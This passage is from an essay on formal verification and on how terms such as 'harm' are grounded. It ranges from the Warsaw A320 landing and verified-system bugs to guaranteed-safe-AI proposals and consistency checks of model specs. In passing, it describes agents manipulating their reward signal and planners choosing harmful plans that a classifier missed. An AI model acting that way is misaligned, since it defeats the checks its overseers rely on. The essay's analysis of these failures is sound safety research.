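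Writing down E can also show that no program could meet the customer's requirement. Suppose the customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to write as a formula, but ordinary lifts have no sensor that can tell one passenger from another, so the customer needs different equipment.

An assistant that exchanges only text with its users is in a similar position. Requests arrive at its boundary, but harms happen later and elsewhere, to people who may never have written to it. To derive "the assistant helps nobody to harm a person" from a rule about messages, the company needs domain knowledge that connects wording with injuries. For example, it might have to assume that anyone who plans a poisoning will ask in terms that its filter catches, which is easy to doubt once it is written down.

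### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Jackson has used this accident as an example of a valid argument with a false premise. Pilots need reverse thrust to slow down on the ground, but in the air it could bring the aircraft down. In his version of the case, the three descriptions are:

- R: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
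- E: the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and the wheel sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn.
- S: the control system makes reverse thrust available exactly when the wheel sensors send pulses.

R follows from E and S by linking the three statements that contain "exactly when". But tyres can slide on a layer of water, so an aircraft can move along a runway without its wheels turning. E was false, and the system blocked reverse thrust when the pilots needed it.

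The accident record differs from this account. According to the Polish authorities' report, which the University of Bielefeld reproduces, the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) both depended on the compression of the shock absorbers in the landing gear. Only the wheel brakes depended on wheel speed. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* reports that the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left one nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only after the second touchdown. The wheel brakes, which needed a wheel speed equivalent to 72 knots, began to work about four seconds after that, probably because of the water. According to the accident archive BAAA, the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, went down an embankment and caught fire,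 and one of the pilots and a passenger died. The official statement of the cause first lists incorrect decisions and actions by the crew, so the control logic was at most part of the explanation.

The example still works with the details corrected. The domain knowledge becomes "both shock absorbers are under load exactly when the aircraft is on the runway", which was false for nine seconds while the aircraft travelled 755 metres.

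Whether E was false, however, depends on what "on the runway" designates. If an aircraft is on the runway as soon as one main wheel touches it, E was false and the derivation proved nothing about this landing. If an aircraft is on the runway only when both sides of the landing gear carry weight, E was true and the system met R, but R was the wrong requirement because it allowed the system to withhold reverse thrust while the aircraft rolled with weight on only one side of the gear. Changing the designation moves the mistake from the domain knowledge to the requirement but doesn't change how much runway the aircraft needs.

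### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

*The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, opens with a failure of the American early-warning system. On 5 October 1960, the station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth. Officials doubted the report because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody retaliated.

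Smith saw no reason to think that a proof of the system's correctness would have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares a program with a specification. Both are formal texts based on the same simplified picture of the world, which Smith called a model. (Logicians use the word differently, and Smith complained that their model theory does not deal with how such pictures relate to the world.) If the picture contains missiles but no moon, the program can agree with the specification completely and still raise the alarm at moonrise. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call this correctness, and proposed the name "relative consistency".

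He also showed how a specification can miss its author's intention even when the picture is accurate. Suppose a program has to find numbers A and B whose product is a given number C. Someone proves that it meets this specification, enters 14, expects 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The author then adds that neither A nor B may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new version.

Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that the difficulty was one of principle. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical cause, and people learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" is impossible even in theory.

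Many computer scientists were furious, but the logician Jon Barwise took a calmer view in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He agreed with Fetzer that nobody can prove mathematically that a physical machine will behave as expected, but pointed out that this is true of all applied mathematics. A theorem about a mathematical description of the solar system applies to the planets only if the description fits them, and astronomers rely on such theorems because they have good evidence that it does. The evidence is unusually good for computers because people designed them to behave as the mathematics requires.

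Barwise was much less confident about everything around the computer. A proof that a program carries out an algorithm does not show that the algorithm was right for the job. Proving that a whole system does its job also requires a description of its surroundings and its users, including what those users believe and want. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with that.

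McCarthy (1989) made a similar division in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, using an example from air traffic control. One specification for a landing-control program covers its messages. For example, the program may clear a plane to land only after receiving a signal that the previous plane has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a mathematical question. The other specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and whether pilots obey instructions. McCarthy called the two kinds "illocutionary" and "perlocutionary", after the distinction philosophers of language draw between ordering people to do something and getting them to do it. He argued that one can sometimes use a theory of pilots and planes to derive from the message rules that planes will land safely. That theory corresponds to E in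 Jackson's scheme.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, objected that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verified software needs no testing. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, what there was left to test. Klein's list included code the proofs take for granted, configurations they don't cover, timing, and whether the kernel's interface is what its designers intended. Paulson also explained why testing can't replace proof. An experienced motorist can learn a good deal about a car from a short drive, but software can be like a car that runs beautifully and explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

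Both sides agree that a proof about software holds only under certain conditions, but they disagree about how much such a proof is worth. That depends partly on how often the conditions fail and how easily people can detect the failures.

### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each system's developers had produced machine-checked proofs of its central protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs.

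| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. |
| Specifications | 2 | A requirement was missing. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed. |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false domain knowledge. Verdi's developers assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but it sometimes returns only part. Chapar's algorithms were designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an old one.

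One of the specification faults involved a disagreement about the word "linearizability". IronFleet contains code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require the safeguard. They regarded this as a bug, since applications generally rely on such a system to carry out each request exactly once. The developers replied that they had set out to prove linearizability, which, as they understood the term, did not include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the source code explaining what the specification left out. The other specification fault was a check in a Chapar example that could never fail, because it repeated a condition the program had just tested.

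For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 known bugs in four widely used systems without such proofs, and 12 were in the protocols. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more features and users. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are also a small sample. Still, the result supports both Smith and Barwise. The proofs seem to have kept bugs out of difficult protocols, and the remaining bugs were in places the proofs did not cover. Those places amounted to only a few hundred lines of code in each system, which made targeted testing practical. The researchers built a toolkit for such testing that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

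### A term with no sharp boundary: PDF

An engineer who suspects a false assumption about whether a network delivers messages twice can test it, but some terms have no boundary sharp enough for such a test. Galois, a company that verifies software, gives the example of the PDF document format in its essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. PDF seems easy to specify formally because it has a published standard, an association that maintains it, and countless examples. DARPA, the American defence research agency, chose PDF as a test for its SafeDocs programme because the format is widespread, complex and sometimes ambiguous, and many different programs read it.

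Galois worked with the PDF Association for several years on a formal specification and designed a new language for writing it. Galois says the specification neither describes what existing PDF readers do nor settles what they should do. Some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but most files in a large collection fall into neither group, and nobody can say whether they are good or bad.

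The essay traces this to the incentives of the companies that make PDF readers. When a file does not open, people blame the reader rather than the program that produced the file. So every reader tries to repair faulty files, but each does it slightly differently, and two readers may display the same file differently. The standard also has oddities. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* explains that a small image placed directly in a page may give its width as "Width" or "W", though other objects in a PDF allow only full names. Anyone writing a formal specification has to decide what a reader should do with an image that uses both names and gives a different width for each.

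People send one another files as PDFs that don't follow the standard exactly, and they expect them to open. Stipulating that a PDF is a file that follows the standard exactly would make the specification precise, and Carnap's advice about invented terms would support doing so, but it wouldn't change what people send or expect to open.

The essay gives reason to believe that precise and coherent specifications can't be written outside a few fields. One unsuccessful project is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the essay also draws on long experience with clients, who often say they have never thought about the situation when asked whether a specification should permit some behaviour. The exceptions are compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels, where designers and users agree on what the system is for and a clear boundary separates it from everything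 else. The essay predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify all of these and then get stuck, because AI can't tell people what they should want from other systems.

### Formal statements written by AI

AI has already made proofs in mathematics easy to produce. A proof assistant such as Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, illustrates this with two lines of code named "FermatsLastTheorem". The code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The actual theorem is about positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

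A correct formal statement can also differ from the theorem people associate with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main theorem, so this is not an error rate. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. A reader who knows only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would probably think Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

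A similar gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had refuted the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted six papers and a Lean proof. According to a separate build report, Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but the papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

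Long chains of definitions make such statements hard to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena estimates that the statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 of them. Many of these describe the sporadic groups, 26 cases that fit no general pattern. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Just stating the Hodge conjecture formally takes over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library.

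Xena argues that the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is its proof. A proof does rule out a statement that is too strong to be true. If a mistake in a definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with something else, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a proof doesn't rule out a statement that is too weak. If a mistake had made one of the categories too broad, the theorem would still be true, and if that category included every group, the theorem would be trivial.

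Testing a statement's consequences has a similar weakness unless one tests in both directions. Anyone who tries small numbers in the faulty version of Fermat's theorem will soon find the counterexample with zeros. But if the translator had handled zero correctly and written "n is at least 4" where the theorem has 3, the statement would be true, and no search for counterexamples would expose the mistake. To find it, the tester has to check whether the statement implies what it should, in this case that no two positive cubes add up to a cube. Either kind of test can detect only the mistakes that somebody has thought to look for.

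A check that is easier to automate is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original, as Amster and colleagues did for Dafny specifications. But it can fail when a word is ambiguous. A good translation of the faulty Fermat statement would begin "for all natural numbers a, b and c". Many textbooks start the natural numbers at 1, but Lean starts them at 0, and comparing the translation with an English original in the same words would not reveal the difference. A back-translation also tends to repeat the names of defined terms, so it may hide a mistake in their definitions. And it can be faithful to a statement whose assumptions contradict one another, as happened with the theorem about Fresnel integrals.

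Human review avoids some of these problems. According to Xena, any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the error in the two lines about Fermat. Few people could read 5,600 lines of definitions with the same attention, and expert readers overlooked the inconsistency in Gödel's much shorter list of axioms for about forty years. Review is easier when reviewers can trust the definitions that a statement uses. Experts have checked the definitions in Lean's standard library, but the library does not yet contain everything that statements like Axiom's need. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support using AI to formalise mathematics on a large scale, but they warn that a hasty effort would more likely do "lasting damage" than merely waste resources.

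A mathematical reviewer can trace each definition down to the basic notions of Lean's logic, but in the assistant rules the chain stops at Harms, which has no definition. A program could translate rule 1 into English and back without error even if the company's engineers took "harm" to mean bodily injury and its customers took it to include losing their savings. To discover the difference, someone would have to show both groups the designation, or ask them about cases such as a surgeon's incision or a bad investment tip, and compare their answers.

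## Formal specifications of AI objectives and values

A company can find out what its engineers and customers mean by "harm", "person" or "consent" by asking them about particular cases. It can't do this for every message an AI system handles, so something has to apply these words automatically. In the case of consent, a log may record that a customer clicked "I agree", but not whether the customer understood the question.

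This limits what a proof that an AI system harms nobody can establish. Such a proof might hold under every reading of Harms, as Burch and Dill's proof held for any arithmetic unit. But under one of those readings every act harms somebody, so an assistant that obeys rule 1 under all of them must allow nothing. A useful proof therefore has to fix a reading, and it applies only to that reading, which may not match what people call harm.

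### A world model, a specification and a verifier

One plan for such proofs comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group, which includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argues that testing can miss serious failures and that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. Three components produce it:

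- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes.

Jackson's satisfaction argument has the same form. Its domain knowledge corresponds to the world model, its machine specification to the AI system's behaviour, and its requirement to the safety specification.

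Suppose an AI system recommends drug doses. The world model predicts the highest concentration in the blood from the dose and the patient's weight, and the safety specification requires that the chance of exceeding a certain limit be at most one in a million. The verifier can establish this by calculation alone. But the result shows that patients are safe only if the model's variables correspond to actual doses and actual blood, its predictions are right, and "above the limit" is a good reading of "harm", which it isn't for a patient who is allergic to the drug.

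Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this second difficulty. They call "harm" a vague predicate, with cases where people disagree about whether someone was harmed. They add that a rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, because the effects of advice depend on many facts. One could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but this requires reliably extracting its beliefs, which is hard when nobody understands its inner workings.

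They rank kinds of safety specification from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would bring if it worked. The levels differ in what ties a word like "harm" to the world:

| Level | Safety specification | What connects "harm" with harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in writing; a pool of people judges the system | The judges' intuitions |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | The AI's reading of the text |
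| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Measurable terms that the authors choose |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks for some human concepts | What the networks learned from examples |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want | The encoding, if anyone could write it |

The guarantee also depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps will then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, provided that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The formula covers only mistaken predictions, and even a perfect world model would not correct a specification that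 defines "harm" incorrectly.

### Critics of guaranteed safe AI

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the Guaranteed Safe AI plan, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the plan's most substantive critics. Dickson wrote that the plan's advocates hope to "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI software in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm, so the plan requires only a quantifiable bound. This fairly describes the 2024 proposal, but a bound of one in a million holds only if the world model is right.

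Hatfield-Dodds objected that some of the proposed world models are far out of reach. One example in the 2024 proposal is a system that screens DNA orders and rejects any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen or toxin. The system's world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said proofs of this kind in biology would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because about 40% of human RNA is unidentified.

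Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If an expert committee lists the forbidden sequences, the machine only has to compare each order with the list, and its designers don't need a theory of disease. But the proof covers only the listed sequences, so it offers no protection against a new pathogen.

Human behaviour is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the specification against all of them. Such a model is a sound over-approximation if it includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asked how anyone could produce one for human psychology. A critic there called it "risible"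 to claim that sound approximations could avoid being vacuous.

The company's assistant shows why this is difficult. If the world model lets people do anything with any message, someone might use even a soup recipe to hide a poison, so only an assistant that says nothing passes the check. If the world model leaves out malicious customers, the guarantee no longer holds once a malicious customer appears.

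*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the more general objection that the mechanisms behind an organism's values evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, so no single utility function (a formula that scores every outcome) can capture them. This is a much bigger problem for a level 7 specification than for a rule that keeps a drone inside a fence.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of these objections and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that an AI system able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a burglar can plan a theft well without predicting how it will affect the owner's health, and an AI system might likewise succeed while predicting very little about the people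 it harms.

The best reply from proponents of world models is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute a particular one. However, making an assumption explicit doesn't make it any easier to confirm.

They would also monitor the system in use and hand control to a backup if the world model seemed to be failing. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. The critic who used the word "risible" was therefore too quick to conclude that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A blood test can show that the world model predicted the wrong concentration, but not that the limit was a poor interpretation of "harm".

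By 2026 AI had made the verifier's work much easier. The 2024 proposal included training AI systems to write formal proofs, and AI agents have since written such proofs on a large scale, as in Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Grounding is easiest to avoid where mathematics already defines the terms. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which an automated method extracted an algorithm from a black-box system and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then proved in Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly. They didn't have to connect "adds" to anything in the world because it has an exact definition.

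### A classifier as the interpretation

A self-driving car has to avoid pedestrians, but nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) cite evidence that rules can only partly specify such categories and that people also need examples. If we define a pedestrian as a figure with legs, a torso and a head, the car has to recognise legs, torsos and heads, which is no easier. The definition also wrongly includes a mannequin on the pavement, and it may miss a person standing behind a large box with only their legs visible.

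Engineers therefore train a neural network on labelled images. But ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive software, assumes complete specifications. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of its recommended methods still apply, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the methods for verification and testing still apply. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the network, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do.

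They also explain why a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification covers every possible input, but a training set contains only some of them and may include few of the rare situations in which people get hurt. Road conditions can also change so that they no longer match the training images.

In logical terms, the network supplies the interpretation: "pedestrian" stands for whatever it labels as one. Suppose engineers prove that the car never hits anything with that label. To draw a conclusion about actual pedestrians, they have to add the network's misses:

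P(hits a pedestrian) ≤ P(hits something labelled "pedestrian") + P(hits a pedestrian the network missed).

The proof shows that the first term on the right is zero, but only evidence about the network can limit the second. If the network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each pedestrian, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in 10,000 encounters is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most misses may not lead to a collision, but the proof does not rule one out after a miss. Misses may also cluster, for instance on a foggy evening.

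The theorem can even be true because the network is useless. If the network never outputs "pedestrian", every car satisfies the rule vacuously, and if it labels everything a pedestrian, a parked car still satisfies the rule.

An average error rate can be misleading when a system searches for the best plan. Suppose an assistant considers 10,000 plans for increasing profits, 100 of which would harm someone, and a classifier catches 99 of those. For a plan picked at random, the chance that it is harmful and undetected is one in 10,000. But if the missed plan is the most profitable one that passes, the assistant will choose it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification for a powerful planner may have to be highly accurate.

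Engineers can sometimes write a specification without using the term that is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one can specify safety for a whole vehicle without specifying what it means to classify an object correctly. A rule against hitting any solid object doesn't require a definition of "pedestrian". The rule isn't enough for good driving, though, because a child beside the road, unlike a lamp post, may run into the road.

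### When the system changes its description of the world

A term can also lose its referent when an AI system learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines this problem. An agent's ontology here is its description of what the environment contains. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, programmers might define the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches from classical to quantum physics, its new description may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it has no obvious way to evaluate the goal.

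One option is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which remain defined after the change. But as de Blanc points out, the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment. The signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

The paper proposes translating the goal. Let U give a value to each state in the old ontology, and let φ translate each state in the new ontology into an old state or a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)), or at the expected value of U if φ gives probabilities. To find φ, a program also looks for a translation in the opposite direction. It translates a state from either ontology into the other, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. It adjusts both translations until these predictions, and the predicted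 observations, match those made without translating as closely as possible.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

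The translation is meant to depend only on structure, but a corridor and its mirror image have the same structure. Here, the agent's unchanged sensors and commands for moving left and right distinguish the two. If what these mean could also change, the mirror-image translation would fit equally well and send the agent to the wrong end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and it does not cover an agent whose sensors are replaced.

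The same thing could happen to the company's assistant. Suppose its first description of the world treats each customer account as a person, and it later learns that a mother and son share account 17. If the translation maps both to "account 17", the old specification can't represent the mother consenting when the son doesn't. The company has to decide whose consent it meant, a question that didn't come up when each account seemed to be one person.

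### Language models as readers of written principles

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models state in ordinary English how the companies want their models to behave. Using a language model to interpret such a document corresponds to level 2 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking. Nobody can run a solver directly on these documents, but researchers have used other methods to look for conflicts.

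*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tests how twelve models respond to requests that set two values against each other, such as one for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Starting from a list of 3,307 values, the researchers used language models to write more than 410,000 of these scenarios. They then scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and measured how far the scores diverged.

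They then had three models judge whether five OpenAI models had followed the Model Spec. A majority of the judges faulted all five models in 0.7% of the scenarios where the models' answers were similar, and in 9.7% of those where the answers differed most. The researchers reasoned that if very different answers all break the rules, the rules may conflict. In some cases, helping seemed to violate a safety principle, while refusing seemed to violate the instruction to assume good intentions.

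The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of answers and o3 to 35.5%. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established theories was not factual. Both judges had the same sentences but interpreted "factual" differently.

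In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) object that models may also disagree because of their training, and that a conflict goes unnoticed if every model resolves it the same way. They therefore examined the text of the August 2026 Model Spec itself. They divided it into 405 rules, each with the situation in which it applies and the behaviour it requires. Checking every pair would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so they sorted related rules of equal authority into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 went through each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing elsewhere in the document resolves the conflict.

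This produced 13 candidate conflicts for a total of $55.62, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. One conflict arises when a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and a program will process the output. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. Another conflict arises if a local law requires the model to omit some information and forbids it to mention the omission, because the Model Spec requires the model to disclose such omissions. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions.

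These conflicts resemble the one between rules 1 and 2 of the assistant rules, because the rules can all be true as long as nobody makes a request that brings them into conflict. One of the five conflicts is more doubtful. In it, a user whose conduct has put a child at risk asks the model to say that she is not a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery. The model can obey both by withholding the reassurance, so this case doesn't seem to meet the researchers' definition of a conflict, although it shows that the document's guidance is unclear.

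The study also can't show that there are only five conflicts. It checked the rules in pairs, and some contradictions arise only among three or more rules. For example, any three of Huemer's four judgements about populations are consistent, so comparing them two at a time would not reveal that all four together are inconsistent.

Asking for evidence made a large difference. When the researchers gave a model the whole document and asked only for conflicts, it reported 9 in one setup and 16 in another, and review confirmed none of them. Given the same 32 groups but not asked for evidence, it reported 221 conflicts, of which three were real. In most of the false alarms, the model had overlooked an exception or an example elsewhere in the text.

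Disagreement between models can also help improve a definition. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes giving the same written rules and real conversations to models from different vendors, then looking for a gap in the rules where their verdicts differ. It uses several vendors because models from one family share biases, so agreement among them doesn't show that a rule is clear.

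### A logic for contradictory verdicts

A language model can also supply the interpretation for a formal logic. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, have a reasoning program send each simple sentence, such as "this incision harms this patient", to a language model. The model answers two questions separately: can it verify the sentence, and can it refute it? There are four main results:

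- verified and not refuted, which counts as true
- refuted and not verified, which counts as false
- both verified and refuted
- neither verified nor refuted

The incision might well fall into the third group, since it both wounds and helps the patient. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement, so a conflict about incisions need not affect conclusions about unrelated topics. The program stores each answer so that the answer can't change partway through an argument.

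The logic's rules provably remain sound and complete when a stored list of a language model's answers serves as the interpretation. This is not very surprising, because sound rules work under every interpretation. The theorem ensures that the program reasons correctly from those answers, but not that the answers are true.

Allen and colleagues tested the answers on 800 factual question-and-answer pairs from two benchmarks. The larger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave a clear true or false verdict on about 59% of the pairs, and both verified and refuted about 30%. On the pairs with clear verdicts, their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.74 on the other. When they had to give a single verdict on every pair, the scores were 0.63 and 0.66. Newer models would probably do better, but many questions about harm lack accepted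 answers, unlike the questions in this test. Allen and colleagues had also not yet built the complete reasoning system.

If the company used this logic, it would learn which acts its model classifies as both harmful and harmless. It would still have to decide whether the assistant may help with them.

### How hard it is to find a consistent reading

Young (2025) asks in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* how hard it is for an AI system to check its own reading of its principles. In the formal version of the problem, a statement contains ambiguous terms, each with exactly two possible senses, and a list of constraints determines which combinations are acceptable. The task is to determine whether at least one choice of senses satisfies every constraint.

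Young gives an example with three principles. "Helpful" means either doing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

- If being helpful means doing what users request, privacy can't mean not recording conversations, because the system needs the history.
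- If being honest means correcting misconceptions, being helpful has to mean serving users' best interests.

Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, so a consistent reading exists. But both senses of each of the three terms appear among those five, so the check hasn't settled what any term means.

Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed choice of senses satisfies the constraints, but a fast method for finding such a choice would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard problem about true-or-false variables, into this problem. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term with two senses, one for each value, and each logical condition becomes a constraint.

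The result assumes that someone has already listed the senses and constraints. It concerns whether a consistent choice exists, not whether the system has chosen the sense its designers intended. Young also asks whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that this question is harder.

An AI system that responds quickly to a complicated question about its principles may still have checked them completely, although Young suggests otherwise. NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows in the hardest cases, and a small set of principles may be easy to check. A developer can also check a fixed set once, before releasing the system. Young's remark that such problems typically need exponential time in the worst case is also out of date. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 showed that 3-SAT does not need exponential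 time, although it remains open whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

### Whether a language model's words refer

If a language model interprets the word "harm", it matters whether the word refers to anything when the model uses it. The argument that it does not starts from how a model learns. A model trained only on text has encountered the word "rabbit" only among other words, without any contact with rabbits, much like Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary. Young mentions the label "stochastic parrots", which some critics use for such systems. The permutation argument seems to support these critics, since any body of text that is true of rabbits is also true of something else under another reading.

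But the permutation argument applies equally to everything people write. If human words still refer, something besides the text fixes their reference. On a causal theory, a language model can perhaps inherit that reference, since it learned the name "Thule" from other people's use of it, as most speakers did. A critic can answer that these theories require an intention to keep the earlier reference, which a model may lack. A defender can reply that training a model to match human usage serves the same purpose as that intention.

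Quigley and Maynard take an intermediate position. They find that language models often match the intended meanings in linguistic tasks and tolerate small changes in wording. But unless the models interact with the world, they lack a history in which their internal states were selected because they led to success there. A model that controls a robot and learns from its mistakes would have more of this history than one trained only on text.

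The company may not need to settle the debate. A thermometer can ground the word "temperature" without understanding it, as long as its readings are right. A language model could likewise ground Harms if its verdicts matched actual harms, including unusual harms and harms in plans that another system chose because they would pass the check. The debate matters more when nobody has decided which verdict is right, because the company then has to know whether it is consulting the model's judgement or only a summary of how people have used the word.

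### Formalising first or grounding first

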